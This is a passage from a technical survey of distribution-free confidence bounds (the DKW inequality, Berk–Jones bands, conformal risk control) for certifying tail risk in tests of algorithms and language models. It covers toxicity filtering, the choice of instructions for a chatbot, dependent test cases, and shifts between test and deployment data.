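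Karimi and colleagues wanted a margin of at most 0.01, which requires 23,026 cases at δ = 0.01. With the roughly 28,000 they ran, M has a weight of 0.0091/0.05, or about 18%. They worked out M from each program's code and the limits on its workloads, not from the differences they observed. The table gives results for five programs per problem, with the CVaR bound as a percentage of the old program's average cost.

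| Problem | Largest possible difference M | Bound on CVaR | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, all items known | 0 | −0.29% to −0.18% | 5 of 5 |
| Traffic routing | 0 for three programs, 0.000001 for two | −0.32% to 0.00% | 4 of 5 |
| Server placement | 0 for three, 134,000 for two | −0.22% to +371.68% | 3 of 5 |
| Matching, items arriving one by one | 4 for two, 328 or 336 for three | −0.42% to +5.54% | 2 of 5 |
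| Admission to a processor batch | 600,000 to 2,250,000 | −4.23% to −2.80% | 5 of 5 |
| Packing, items arriving one by one | 0 for two, 240 for three | 0.00% to +93.07% | 0 of 5 |
| Packing virtual machines | Not needed | −5.17% to −4.85% | 5 of 5 |

The virtual-machine problem has a finite set of workloads, and Karimi and colleagues ran all of them, so its five certificates involve no sampling error. DKW therefore accounts for 19 of the 24 certificates, from 30 attempts.

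M is 0 when a program calculates its own solution, compares it with the old program's and returns whichever is better. Two of the server-placement programs omit this check, which would have taken a few lines of code. Their workloads have at most 70 sites, and at least three of these become servers. Each of the remaining sites, at most 67, can cost up to 2,000, so M is 134,000. M has 18% of the weight, so it adds about 24,300 to the bound. That is several times the old program's average cost, and no realistic saving could offset it.

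The fallback does not guarantee a certificate. In the packing problem where items arrive one by one, two programs reverted to the old rule, so the difference was always 0 and never negative. A program can still get a certificate when M is large. In the batch-admission problem, M was at least 600,000, but costs are also large, and all five programs passed.

The certificates can greatly understate the improvement. For small server-placement problems, Karimi and colleagues calculated the lowest possible cost on 28,000 workloads. The old program's gap from this minimum averaged 2,173 over its worst 5% of workloads. The five new programs reduced that average by 1,685 to 2,157, but the CVaR of the difference guaranteed a reduction of only 6 to 28. The guarantee is loose because the workloads with the worst differences need not be the ones with the worst gaps.

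Karimi and colleagues state several limits. A certificate applies only to the workload distribution used in the test and only relative to one old program, so two programs certified against the same old one still need a direct comparison. Deriving M by hand can be hard and may produce a very conservative value. The certificates cover cost but not speed, and many of the server-placement programs exceeded their time limit on new workloads.

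### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates how a system behaves by simulating a formal model of it many times. Budde and colleagues found that many of its tools use approximate intervals that miss the true value more often than the stated confidence allows. They recommended DKW for average rewards. A reward is any number the model accumulates during a run, such as elapsed time. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, by the same team, extends the method to quantiles, CVaR and other risk measures, and adds the first two to the simulation tool MODES.

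The team tried MODES on three standard models. One simulates collecting a set of coupons and has 17 billion states, another simulates computers electing a leader, and the third simulates an embedded control system. They treated low rewards as the bad outcome, so their CVaR is the average over the lowest 30% of runs. The table gives each estimate with its interval.

| Model | Runs | Mean | 30% quantile | Average of lowest 30% |
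|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons | 100 | 13.11 (at least 10.08) | 10 (9 to 11) | 8.90 (4.56 to 10.14) |
| Coupons | 1,000 | 12.90 (at least 11.82) | 10 (10 to 11) | 8.71 (7.28 to 9.21) |
| Leader election | 100 | 1.17 (at least 0.89) | 1 (1 to 1) | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.00) |
| Embedded system | 100 | 0.35 (no interval) | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.20) | No interval |
| Embedded system | 1,000 | 0.33 (no interval) | 0.17 (0.15 to 0.19) | No interval |

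The table has gaps because the tool lacked some limits on the reward. It had no upper limit, so it could not give upper bounds on the means. For the embedded system, it could not find a lower limit either, so it gave no interval for the mean or the CVaR. The quantile intervals don't need these limits and are available for every model.

The limit can matter a lot when there are few runs. In the leader-election row, with 100 runs and δ = 0.05, the two-sided margin is 0.136, which is 45% of the 30% tail. Low rewards are bad here, so the lowest possible reward, 0, plays the role of M and has 45% of the weight. The lower end of the interval is therefore 0.55, although the observed average is 1.00. For the coupon model, going from 100 runs to 1,000 cuts the weight of the limit to 14% and narrows the interval from 5.58 to 1.93.

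A tester may want to keep adding runs until an interval is narrow enough. It is invalid to recompute an ordinary DKW interval after each batch and stop at a convenient moment, just as it is invalid to add cases after seeing a failure. The team instead fixes a series of stages in advance, with n, 4n, 9n runs and so on, and assigns them failure probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. By the union bound, all the intervals hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − δ, so the tester can stop at any stage.

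## Narrower bounds for rare, large losses

The DKW inequality adds the same margin at every threshold t, although the variance of the observed share of losses above t, S(t)(1 − S(t))/n, shrinks in the tail. With 10,000 cases, the DKW margin is 0.0122. This is about 2.4 standard deviations of the observed share when half of all losses exceed t, 22 when 0.3% exceed it, and 71 when 0.03% exceed it.

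### How the number of cases grows

Suppose a tester wants to certify that S(t) is at most p, and a share p/2 of the test losses exceeds t. The margin can then be at most p/2. With DKW, a margin that small takes 2 ln(1/δ)/p² cases, or about 6/p² at δ = 0.05. A margin of z standard deviations is roughly z√(p/n), which equals p/2 when n = 4z²/p. Making p ten times smaller then takes about ten times as many cases, compared with a hundred times as many under DKW. If the bound covers every threshold, z has to grow with n, but it grows extremely slowly.

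The table gives the number of cases at δ = 0.05. The last two columns use results by Reeve, which the next two subsections explain.

| Limit p | DKW | Local bound, tail probabilities up to p | Variance-adaptive bound, all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | 1,900 | 6,700 |
| 0.1% | 6 million | 19,500 | 69,000 |
| 0.01% | 600 million | 195,000 | 710,000 |

### Bounds for one part of the scale

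A tester who only cares about the tail can ask for a bound that holds at every threshold there and nowhere else. Reeve's main theorem gives one. For a tail probability S, let ω(S) be the shortfall that solves

(S − ω) ln((S − ω)/S) + (1 − S + ω) ln((1 − S + ω)/(1 − S)) = ln(1/δ)/n.

The left side is the function K from the proof of the DKW inequality. If S is below 1 − δ^(1/n), the exact bound for a test without failures, the equation has no solution and ω(S) is S. By the theorem, for any fixed interval of thresholds, with probability at least 1 − δ, S(t) − Ŝ(t) is at most the largest ω(S(t)) in the interval at every threshold in it. If the interval is the whole scale, the largest ω is just under the DKW margin. In the tail, ω shrinks with S, so the margin is the value of ω at the lowest threshold in the interval.

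For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right side of the equation is 0.0003. If the interval contains the thresholds whose tail probability is at most 1%, then S = 0.01 at its lower end, and ω is 0.0024 after rounding up. The DKW margin is 0.0122, about five times as large.

This interval depends on F, which the tester doesn't know, but the tester can use the observed shares to show that a threshold lies inside it. Let t₀ be the threshold where S is exactly 0.01. If the bound holds, the observed share at t₀ is at least 0.01 − 0.0024 = 0.0076. Since Ŝ never increases with t, every threshold below t₀ also has an observed share of at least 0.0076. A threshold with a smaller observed share must lie above t₀, where the bound applies. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that S(t) ≤ Ŝ(t) + 0.0024 at every threshold that fewer than 0.76% of test losses exceed. Converting the losses to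 uniform numbers, as in the DKW proof, extends this argument to losses that take only a few values.

| Tail probabilities covered | Margin | Usable where the observed share is below |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0123 | any value |
| Up to 10% | 0.0073 | 9.27% |
| Up to 1% | 0.0024 | 0.76% |
| Up to 0.1% | 0.0007 | 0.03% |

The tester has to choose the row before the test. Choosing it afterwards because it gives the best figure would repeat the privacy auditors' mistake.

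*Local Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz confidence bands* (Maillard, 2020) gives exact formulas, for continuous losses, for the probability that the gap exceeds a margin somewhere in an interval. The formulas extend Smirnov's 1944 method. For the top of the scale, the formula is a single sum over the number of losses above the threshold, and a computer can search for the margin that makes the sum equal δ. For tail probabilities up to 1% with 10,000 cases, this margin is about 0.0019, so Reeve's 0.0024 is about a quarter larger than necessary. Maillard recommends computing the exact margin instead of using the DKW formula, especially when n is small. The paper's motivating example is CVaR, which depends only on the quantiles beyond a known level.

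Blanchard and Voráček (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Local Glivenko-Cantelli*, prove that the largest gap in an interval behaves much like the gap at the threshold where the variance is largest. This is a step towards their result on estimating many probabilities at once, and they leave its constants unspecified. A tester can therefore use it to see how the margin scales, but not to calculate the margin.

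### A margin that narrows along the whole scale

A local bound has a constant margin inside its interval and doesn't apply outside it. To cover the whole scale with a margin that follows the variance, a tester can cut the scale into slices. Within each slice the tail probability changes by at most a fixed factor b, such as 1.1, so one margin suits the whole slice. Each slice gets its own local bound and an equal share of δ. The tail probability shrinks by a factor of b from slice to slice, so it falls from near 1 to 1/n in about log_b(n) slices.

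Reeve's version of this result allows for 2⌈log_b(n)⌉ slices, counting those near the top and bottom of the distribution. With n = 10,000 and b = 1.1 there are 194, so each gets a failure probability of 0.05/194. The margin at a threshold with tail probability S is then roughly

b × √(2S(1 − S) ln(194/0.05)/n),

with a minimum of 1/n. The unknown S appears on both sides of the bound, but Reeve also solves for it, which gives a limit on S(t) in terms of Ŝ(t) alone. In the invented test, the limits are 3.84% at 0.5, 0.63% at 0.9 and 0.14% at 0.99. DKW gives 4.23%, 1.53% and 1.23%.

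Covering all slices replaces ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 with ln(194/0.05) = 8.3, which widens the margin by a factor of about 1.7. This factor is only slightly larger for a much larger test, because the number of slices grows like the logarithm of n and the margin depends on the logarithm of that number. With a billion cases, the 8.3 becomes 9.1.

Bartl and Mendelson (2023) prove in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* that no method can avoid this limitation altogether. They show that a margin proportional to √(S(1 − S)) can hold at all thresholds where S(1 − S) is above some level Δ, but only if Δ is at least a constant times (log log n)/n. This is because the gap, measured in standard deviations, gets a nearly independent chance to be large each time the tail probability shrinks by a constant factor. Their proof compares the gap with a random walk divided by the square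 root of its number of steps. The largest value of that ratio over the first r steps averages at least a constant times √(log log r). Below the level Δ, positive and negative errors no longer cancel, and the error is about as large as F̂ or F itself. Bartl and Mendelson don't specify their constants either, so Reeve's version is the usable one for an actual test.

The same idea works for events other than "loss above t". Alon and colleagues explained that the ratio of S to Ŝ cannot be bounded uniformly, but the gap between them divided by √S can. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's inequality does this for any family of events with finite VC dimension, such as "toxicity above s and unhelpfulness above u". *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (Portier, 2026) reduces the inequality's leading constant from 4 to 3/2 with an elementary proof. For plain thresholds, the improved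 bound is still weaker than Reeve's. With 10,000 cases and no loss above t, it limits S(t) to about 0.53%, because it has to allow for 20,001 ways of splitting the data instead of 194 slices.

### The Berk–Jones band

Robert Berk and Douglas Jones proposed a test in 1979 for whether data come from a given distribution. Inverting the test gives a confidence band that narrows in the tail and needs no slices. The band uses the sorted losses L₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ L₍ₙ₎. If the loss is continuous, F(L₍ᵢ₎), the true share of cases below the i-th smallest loss, has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. For any model, this is the Beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1. With 100 cases, the standard deviation is about 0.05 for F(L₍₅₀₎) and about 0.01 for F(L₍₁₀₀₎).

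The band sets a lower bound bᵢ on each F(L₍ᵢ₎), chosen so that every bound has the same small probability s of being too high. Each bᵢ is therefore the s-quantile of the Beta distribution of F(L₍ᵢ₎). The critical value is the s for which all n lower bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. The union bound would allow s = δ/n, but neighbouring lower bounds tend to fail together, so s can be larger.

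With two cases, the arithmetic fits on a line. The floors are b₁ = 1 − √(1 − s) and b₂ = √s, and the probability that both hold is 1 − s − (b₂ − b₁)². Setting this to 0.95 gives s = 0.027, slightly more than the 0.025 from the union bound. For larger tests the tester needs a computer:

1. Choose n and δ, and guess a value of s.
2. For each i from 1 to n, compute bᵢ, the s-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1.
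3. Compute the probability that n sorted uniform numbers all lie at or above their floors. Published software does this exactly.
4. If the probability is above 1 − δ, raise s. If it is below, lower s. Repeat, halving the range each time, until s is accurate enough.
5. Sort the test losses. From L₍ᵢ₎ up to the next loss, report S(t) ≤ 1 − bᵢ.

Only the last step uses the losses, so a tester can do the earlier steps before the test. Tied losses only make the band more conservative, for the same reason as with DKW.

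The limit 1 − bᵢ is the Clopper–Pearson bound for n − i losses above the threshold, with s in place of δ. The Berk–Jones band consists of these exact binomial bounds at all observed losses, with s just small enough that they all hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a normal approximation gives s ≈ 0.0008. Splitting δ evenly among about 60 thresholds fixed in advance would give each the same level, but the band covers every threshold.

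| Method (95% confidence) | S(0.5), 300 losses above | S(0.9), 30 above | S(0.99), none above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKW | 4.23% | 1.53% | 1.23% |
| Reeve, tail probabilities up to 1% | no bound | 0.54% | 0.24% |
| Reeve, all thresholds | 3.84% | 0.63% | 0.14% |
| Berk–Jones | about 3.6% | about 0.5% | about 0.07% |
| Binomial, one threshold fixed beforehand | 3.30% | 0.41% | 0.030% |

The Berk–Jones band also gives a tighter bound on CVaR, because any band converts into a CVaR bound in the same way. With DKW, the largest possible loss M has a weight of 24.5% in the bound on the mean loss in the worst 5% of cases, and 100% in the bound for the worst 1%. With the Berk–Jones band, these weights fall to about 1.4% and 7%.

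A tester who needs only the upper quantiles can narrow the bounds a little further. Snell and colleagues truncate the band by dropping the floors under the smaller losses. Having fewer floors to satisfy allows a larger s, which raises the remaining floors. If the target is the worst 10% of cases, the band starts at the first floor that reaches 0.9, and the tester recalculates s for each possible starting point. Snell and colleagues also describe a version that drops the very largest losses, for a tester who wants quantiles between, say, the 85% and 95% levels. A truncated band gives no useful limit in the range it leaves out.

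### Quantile Risk Control

Snell and colleagues were the first to use these bands to certify a model's losses, in their method Quantile Risk Control. Their fullest comparison used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a model detects 80 kinds of object. A trained network gives each kind a score, and the system returns every kind that scores above a cut-off. The loss, which lies between 0 and 1, is 1 minus the average of two rates: the share of the kinds present that the system returns, and the share of the kinds absent that it leaves out.

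In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 500 images to compute the bounds and 1,500 to check them. They tried 500 cut-offs and picked the one with the lowest guaranteed loss. To keep 95% confidence after this choice, they divided δ = 0.05 among the 500 cut-offs, which leaves 0.0001 for each. The table shows the average guarantee and the loss on the 1,500 held-out images at the cut-off each method picked.

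| Method | 90% quantile: guaranteed | Observed | Worst 10%: guaranteed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW at separate quantile levels | 0.287 | 0.150 | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| Exact counterpart of the DKW band | 0.287 | 0.150 | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Binomial at separate quantile levels | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.179 | 0.134 | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | not tested | not tested | 0.419 | 0.207 |

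With 500 images and δ = 0.0001, the DKW margin formula gives 0.096. To bound the 90% quantile, the tester therefore has to use the 99.6% sample quantile, which is the third-largest of the 500 losses. For the worst 10%, M has 96% of the weight, which gives the DKW figure of 0.971.

The 1.0 in the top row is partly an artefact of how the experiment used DKW. Snell and colleagues bounded 50 separate quantile levels and split δ again among them, although a DKW bound already covers all levels. That raised the margin to 0.115, more than the whole 10% tail. Every cut-off then had the same guarantee of 1.0, so the method had no basis for choosing one. Its observed loss was 0.5, the same as for a system that returns all 80 kinds of object or none. The fair comparison for a DKW band is the 0.971 in the next row, and the Berk–Jones bound is less than half of that.

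The best guarantee, 0.419, is about twice the observed 0.207. Much of this gap comes from searching 500 cut-offs with only 500 images. At δ = 0.0001, a failure rate of 1.8% is still consistent with no failures in 500 cases, so M has at least 18% of the weight in any Berk–Jones bound on the worst 10%. Nearby cut-offs also produce almost the same losses, so dividing δ by 500 is stricter than necessary.

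For the 90% quantile, the binomial bound was 0.166, tighter than the 0.179 from the Berk–Jones band, which covers all quantiles at once. Choosing the quantile in advance usually gives a tighter bound, but here the gain was small. For the mean, a method designed for means gave an upper bound of 0.055, compared with 0.088 from Berk–Jones. The observed mean was 0.048.

In other experiments, Snell and colleagues fixed one cut-off beforehand and compared the bounds on MS-COCO, CIFAR-100 (photographs with one label each) and Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The truncated band gave the lowest limits on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, the Berk–Jones band failed at one or more points in 2.0% of trials, and the version truncated at both ends did so in 4.1%, close to the 5% allowed.

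### Tailoring the band to a target

The truncated band is a simple way to use more of δ on the large losses. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, by Deng, Zollo and colleagues, goes further by using a computer to choose all n floors. Software can calculate the probability that a set of floors all hold, and how this probability changes when one floor moves. It can therefore search for the floors that give the lowest bound on a chosen figure while keeping a 95% chance that they all hold. The floors are valid only if they don't depend on the test losses, so the tester should run the search on separate data.

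One experiment applied these methods to a classifier of toxic comments, with only 100 cases from one demographic group. The upper bounds on the average loss over the worst 25% of cases were 0.912 with Berk–Jones, 0.864 with the truncated band and 0.855 with the optimised band. The optimised band improved only slightly on the truncated band here, but it also bounded the mean loss at 0.23, compared with 0.25 for Berk–Jones and 0.50 for the truncated band.

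Deng and colleagues also bound measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every case has the same loss and close to 1 when a few cases account for nearly all the loss. For this they need both sides of the band, and they get the upper side from the floors by symmetry, since 1 minus a uniform number is also uniform.

### Choosing instructions for a chatbot

Prompt Risk Control, by Zollo and colleagues, applies the same bands to the instructions that precede a user's question. The method computes a bound for each candidate instruction and keeps those whose bound is below the organisation's limit. Because the bounds hold for all candidates together, the organisation can reuse the same data to choose any of the remaining instructions, for instance the most helpful.

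The toxicity experiment described earlier used 3,500 conversations. If the tester divides δ = 0.05 equally among the 20 candidates, each gets 0.0025. Certifying the 92.5% limit would then require 95.4% of an instruction's test answers to score 0.05 or less with DKW, but only about 93.8% with a binomial bound. An instruction that satisfies the limit by a small margin may therefore pass the binomial test and fail the DKW test.

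In another experiment, a language model summarised patients' medical questions for doctors, and the limit was a Gini coefficient of 0.33. With 500 test questions, the instruction chosen under this limit gave somewhat worse summaries on average than the one that did best on average, but it spread the errors more evenly.

### When the target is known: conformal tail risk control

A confidence band's bound on any one average of quantiles is usually looser than necessary, because the band covers all such averages at once. Chen and colleagues used this observation to design a method that filters a language model's answers so that the CVaR of their toxicity, or another chosen tail measure, stays below a limit α.

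The method uses two scores for each answer, one that the organisation trusts, such as human ratings, and one from a cheap automatic rater. For every test prompt, the model writes many answers, and the filter keeps those with an automatic score below some cut-off. The loss for the prompt is the worst trusted score among the remaining answers, so raising the cut-off never lowers the loss. The tester chooses the highest cut-off for which the upper bound on the CVaR is at most α at that cut-off and all lower ones. In use, the system generates answers until one has an automatic score below the cut-off. A looser bound leads to a lower cut-off, so the system needs more attempts and uses more computing time.

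Chen and colleagues bound the CVaR by adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed CVaR. To get the standard error, they raise every loss below the β-quantile to that quantile, take the standard deviation of the resulting losses, and divide it by (1 − β)√n. In the invented test of 10,000 cases, the worst 500 losses average 0.59. Suppose the 95% quantile is 0.42 and the worst 500 losses have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is then about 0.010, which gives a limit of 0.61, compared with 0.73 from DKW.

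They tested the method on the language model LLaMA 2 7B with 10,000 prompts, 6,000 for choosing the cut-off and 4,000 for checking it. They used Detoxify in place of human raters, and a copy of it retrained on a biased sample as the cheap rater. The limits α ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, and the tail was the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of prompts. The realised CVaR stayed below the limit with all three bounds. It was closest to the limit with their own bound, followed by Berk–Jones and then DKW. Their method also needed the fewest attempts per answer, and its advantage grew as the tail became more extreme.

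This last result follows from the margin formula. Chen and colleagues used the two-sided DKW margin, which is 0.0175 for 6,000 prompts. The DKW bound then assigns the highest possible score, 1, to 17.5% of the worst 10%, so it is at least 0.175 even if every test loss is 0, and it could never certify the strictest limit of 0.15.

The tighter bound has a weaker guarantee. Chen and colleagues call their guarantee finite-sample, but their theorem shows only that the confidence approaches 95% as n grows, whereas the DKW and Berk–Jones bounds hold at every n. The difference matters most for rare failures, such as the earlier example of a loss that occurs once in 100,000 cases. If the test records only zeros, the observed CVaR and its standard error are both 0, so their bound is 0 too, while the DKW and Berk–Jones bands would still give M some weight. The approximation is reasonable with thousands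 of cases and moderately common losses, as in the toxicity experiment, but it is a poor basis for claims about failures the test may have missed.

### Controlling the risk on average

Other recent methods for language models give up the 95% confidence instead. *Conformal risk control* (2024) chooses a setting of the system so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the tester adds one imaginary case with a loss of 1 to the n observed ones, which raises the average by at most 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 cases this is 0.0001, compared with 0.0122 for the DKW bound on a mean. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses conformal risk control to keep a safety measure within a limit while balancing it against another objective, and needs no access to the models' inner workings.

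The small margin is possible because the expectation also averages over the draw of the test cases. If 1,000 teams each calibrate a system this way, the average of their true risks is at most α, but many teams may have a true risk above α, so a team that has to vouch for its own system needs a high-probability bound.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the approach from the mean loss to CVaR and accounts for the calibration step during training instead of only adding it at the end. The guarantee requires the loss to move in only one direction as the setting increases. It also requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is a slightly weaker condition than i.i.d.

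*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption about the cases. Its method adjusts the filter after every answer and limits the CVaR of the losses that have occurred, even if an adversary chooses the cases. It uses a formula by Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, in which CVaR is the smallest value, over all numbers c, of c plus 1/(1 − β) times the average excess of the losses above c. The method learns c and the filter setting together.

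After T answers, the CVaR is at most α plus a constant divided by √T. For losses between 0 and 1 and the worst 10% of answers, the researchers' constants make this excess about 0.3 in the worst case after 10,000 answers. A guarantee that holds for any sequence of cases requires far more of them before it limits the tail much. The researchers also tested the method on portfolio management and on the toxicity of language models.

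## Checking that the conditions hold

The DKW inequality and the bands that narrow in the tail both assume that the tester draws the cases independently from the distribution of interest, uses them to test one model once, and measures each loss correctly. When an assumption fails, the formulas still produce a bound that looks no different from a valid one.

### Users' cases differ from the test cases

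The test bounds S(t) for cases from the test's source, but the organisation cares about S′(t), the same probability for a user's case. Karimi and colleagues include this warning with their certificates, and two inequalities show how large an error a mismatch between test cases and users' cases can cause.

The total variation distance η between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under them. "The loss exceeds t" is such an event, so S′(t) ≤ S(t) + η for every t. If the DKW bound on S holds, it follows that

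S′(t) ≤ Ŝ(t) + ε + η at every threshold.

The confidence is still 1 − δ, because η is a fixed number and adds no chance of error. For example, suppose 98% of users' cases follow the test's distribution and 2% are of a kind the test left out. Then η is 0.02, and if the model fails on all of that 2%, S′(t) is almost exactly S(t) + 0.02.

The other inequality assumes that no case is more than Γ times as likely in deployment as in the test. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of case x in the test and in deployment, this means q(x) ≤ Γp(x) for every x. Summing both sides over the cases with a loss above t gives S′(t) ≤ ΓS(t). The table applies both inequalities to the Berk–Jones bounds for the invented test of 10,000 cases.

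| Threshold t | Bound on S(t) | Bound on S′(t) if η = 0.02 | Bound on S′(t) if Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.07% | 2.07% | 0.21% |

For rare losses, a bound on the ratio is much more useful than a bound on the distance. But Γ is infinite if the test left out any kind of case that users bring.

If the tester knows how the mix of cases has changed, correcting for it directly gives a tighter bound. Suppose 5% of the test cases were in Spanish but 15% of users' cases are, and cases within each language are distributed as before. Γ is then 3, which raises the DKW bound on the fraction of losses above 0.5 from 4.23% to 12.7%. Suppose also that 60 of the 500 Spanish test cases and 240 of the other 9,500 had losses above 0.5. The tester can bound each group separately, using δ/2 for each, and weight the two bounds by 15% and 85%, which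 gives a bound of 6.0%.

η and Γ cannot be determined from the test data, because two companies could run the same test, get the same losses, and deploy the model to entirely different users. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a formal version of this for decision systems assessed from old records. If the records never include an action the new system takes, two environments can produce identical records even though the new system's low quantile is −1 in one and +1 in the other.

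Data from deployment can help check whether the test losses come from the same distribution. Underwood and Paillusson (2024), in *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions*, bound the error in estimating the largest gap between two distribution functions from a sample of each. With 10,000 continuous losses from each source, their formula puts the observed gap within 0.023 of the true one with 95% confidence. An observed gap of 0.06 therefore shows, with the same confidence, that the distributions differ by at least 0.037 at some threshold. This comparison can detect a difference, but it is a poor way to correct the bound, because a tester who has scored 10,000 users' cases can apply DKW to them directly, with a margin of 0.0122.

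Collecting users' prompts without scoring them is cheaper, but it cannot establish that η is small. Suppose prompts vary continuously, and replace their distribution with a list of a trillion prompts drawn from it. Samples of 10,000 from the list and from the original look alike, yet the total variation distance between them is 1. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* <!-- -->

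The 2026 paper compares the two distributions after smoothing both, and its confidence bounds hold simultaneously for every amount of smoothing. However, a small distance between the smoothed distributions does not imply the inequality for S′(t), because a model may fail on one prompt and succeed on a nearly identical one.

### Cases that depend on each other

Ten thousand losses are not 10,000 independent cases if the tester ran 2,000 prompts five times each or wrote five variants of each of 2,000 prompts. In the extreme case where a prompt always produces the same loss, the test contains only 2,000 cases, but a tester who enters n = 10,000 in the formula still uses a margin of 0.0122. For a continuous loss, the resulting bound is false at one or more thresholds in about 55% of tests, since 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

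The tester can detect this dependence by comparing runs of the same prompt. Suppose 3% of all answers fail, meaning their loss is above 0.5. If runs are independent, a prompt that failed once should fail on a second run 3% of the time. If it fails half the time, the runs are strongly dependent. Dependence is harder to spot when nobody recorded its source, for example when one person wrote hundreds of the prompts from a single template.

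The simplest repair is to keep one randomly chosen run per prompt, which leaves 2,000 independent cases and a margin of 0.0274. The tester can also keep all the runs but count prompts instead of runs. To find the margin this requires, let m be the number of prompts and divide the runs into five sets, each with one run of every prompt. The DKW inequality with n = m applies to each set. The observed curve for all the runs is the average of the five sets' curves, so its largest flattering gap is at most D, the average of the sets' largest flattering gaps.

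The function max(x² − a, 0) is convex for x ≥ 0, so its mean at D is at most its mean for a single set. By DKW that mean is at most exp(−2ma)/(2m), the area under exp(−2mx) from a onwards. Dividing by ε² − a bounds the probability that D exceeds ε, and choosing a = ε² − 1/(2m) gives

P(D > ε) ≤ e × exp(−2mε²).

With 2,000 prompts, the margin is 0.0316. This is wider than the margin for one run per prompt, even though the extra runs make Ŝ(t) less variable, because the proof allows for any dependence between runs.

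A tester who accepts approximate confidence can resample whole groups by drawing 2,000 prompts with replacement from the original 2,000, keeping all five runs of each, and recording how far the new curve F̂ rises above the original. After a few thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these gaps serves as the margin. The margin is about 0.021 if runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 at every threshold. Resampling individual runs would break up the groups and bring the margin back to about 0.0122. Neither kind of resampling can produce a loss larger than the largest in the test.

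Some tests have no separate groups because each case affects the next. For example, an agent may carry its memory from one task to the next through a long series. *Uniform Chernoff and Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-type inequalities for Markov chains and related processes* (2012) gives an inequality for Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the present one. To use it, the tester has to know beforehand how quickly the effect of the chain's starting state fades.

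Jerison (2026), in *A data-dependent DKW inequality for regenerative Markov chains*, reduces the need for this knowledge. The inequality applies to chains that restart now and then from a fresh random state, as an agent does when someone wipes its memory. The stretches between restarts, called tours, must be independent and identically distributed, and the probability that a tour lasts longer than t steps must be at most Be^(−γt) for known constants B and γ. Suppose the tester observes K tours with n steps in total, the longest of M steps, and let mⱼ be the number of tours longer than j steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between the observed and long-run distribution functions is at most the sum of

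- (1/√(2n)) × Σⱼ √(min{(mⱼ/n) ln(6n/(δmⱼ)), 2mⱼ²/n}), for j from 0 to M − 1
- M√K / (n√(δ/3))
- (2/(n√(δ/3))) × [(ln(BK)/γ) √ln(3/δ) + 1/(1 − e^(−γ/2))].

Only the last line contains B and γ, and it shrinks roughly like 1/n, faster than the other lines. Suppose a million steps are split into 100,000 tours of ten steps each, with δ = 0.05. The first two lines add up to 0.030. The last line adds 0.002 if B = 10 and γ = 0.2, but 0.046 if the tester can only prove γ = 0.01. For a million independent cases and the same δ, the two-sided DKW margin is 0.0014.

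Jerison explains why some prior knowledge of the tour length is unavoidable. Suppose a chain spends half its time in each of two regions, rarely moves between them, and restarts only in one. A test may record thousands of short tours before the chain first crosses over. We can infer from these tours that long ones are rare, but not how long they last, and a single long tour could change the whole distribution of losses.

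### The benchmark is fixed

Many testers run a model repeatedly on the same published problems. They don't draw the problems at random, so the only randomness is in the model's answers. Testers can use the results to draw conclusions about these problems or, with further assumptions, about new problems of the same kind.

In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) shows how different the two answers can be. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, every repetition scores exactly 50%, with no sampling error, but a new set of problems could contain more hard ones. Ye cites an analysis of repeated code-writing tests in which an interval that pooled all the answers was about twice as wide as needed for the same problems and about half as wide as needed for new ones.

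For a fixed set of problems, the answers are independent but not identically distributed, because some problems are harder than others. DKW with Massart's constant assumes identical distributions. Ye has no proof that it holds for a finite test in this setting, although exact calculations for up to ten problems and simulations with 50 and 200 showed no violation. Ye proves a substitute bound with a two-sided margin of 5.22/√m for m problems at δ = 0.05, compared with 1.36/√m from Massart's constant. For 1,000 problems, the margins are 0.165 and 0.043, respectively.

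Most of that difference comes from the method of proof. Ye shows that the largest gap rarely exceeds its average by much, and that the average is at most 4/√m, but in simulations the average was about 0.36/√m. Ye notes that Hoeffding's inequality with δ divided among the thresholds gives a tighter bound, and with 31 thresholds it gives 0.060.

The inequality with the factor of e in *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* gives a tighter bound that is still valid when problems differ in difficulty. For 1,000 problems, its margin is 0.045 for a tail bound and 0.048 for a two-sided bound. For a fixed benchmark, the two-sided margin is therefore about 13% wider than the two-sided DKW margin, rather than four times as wide.

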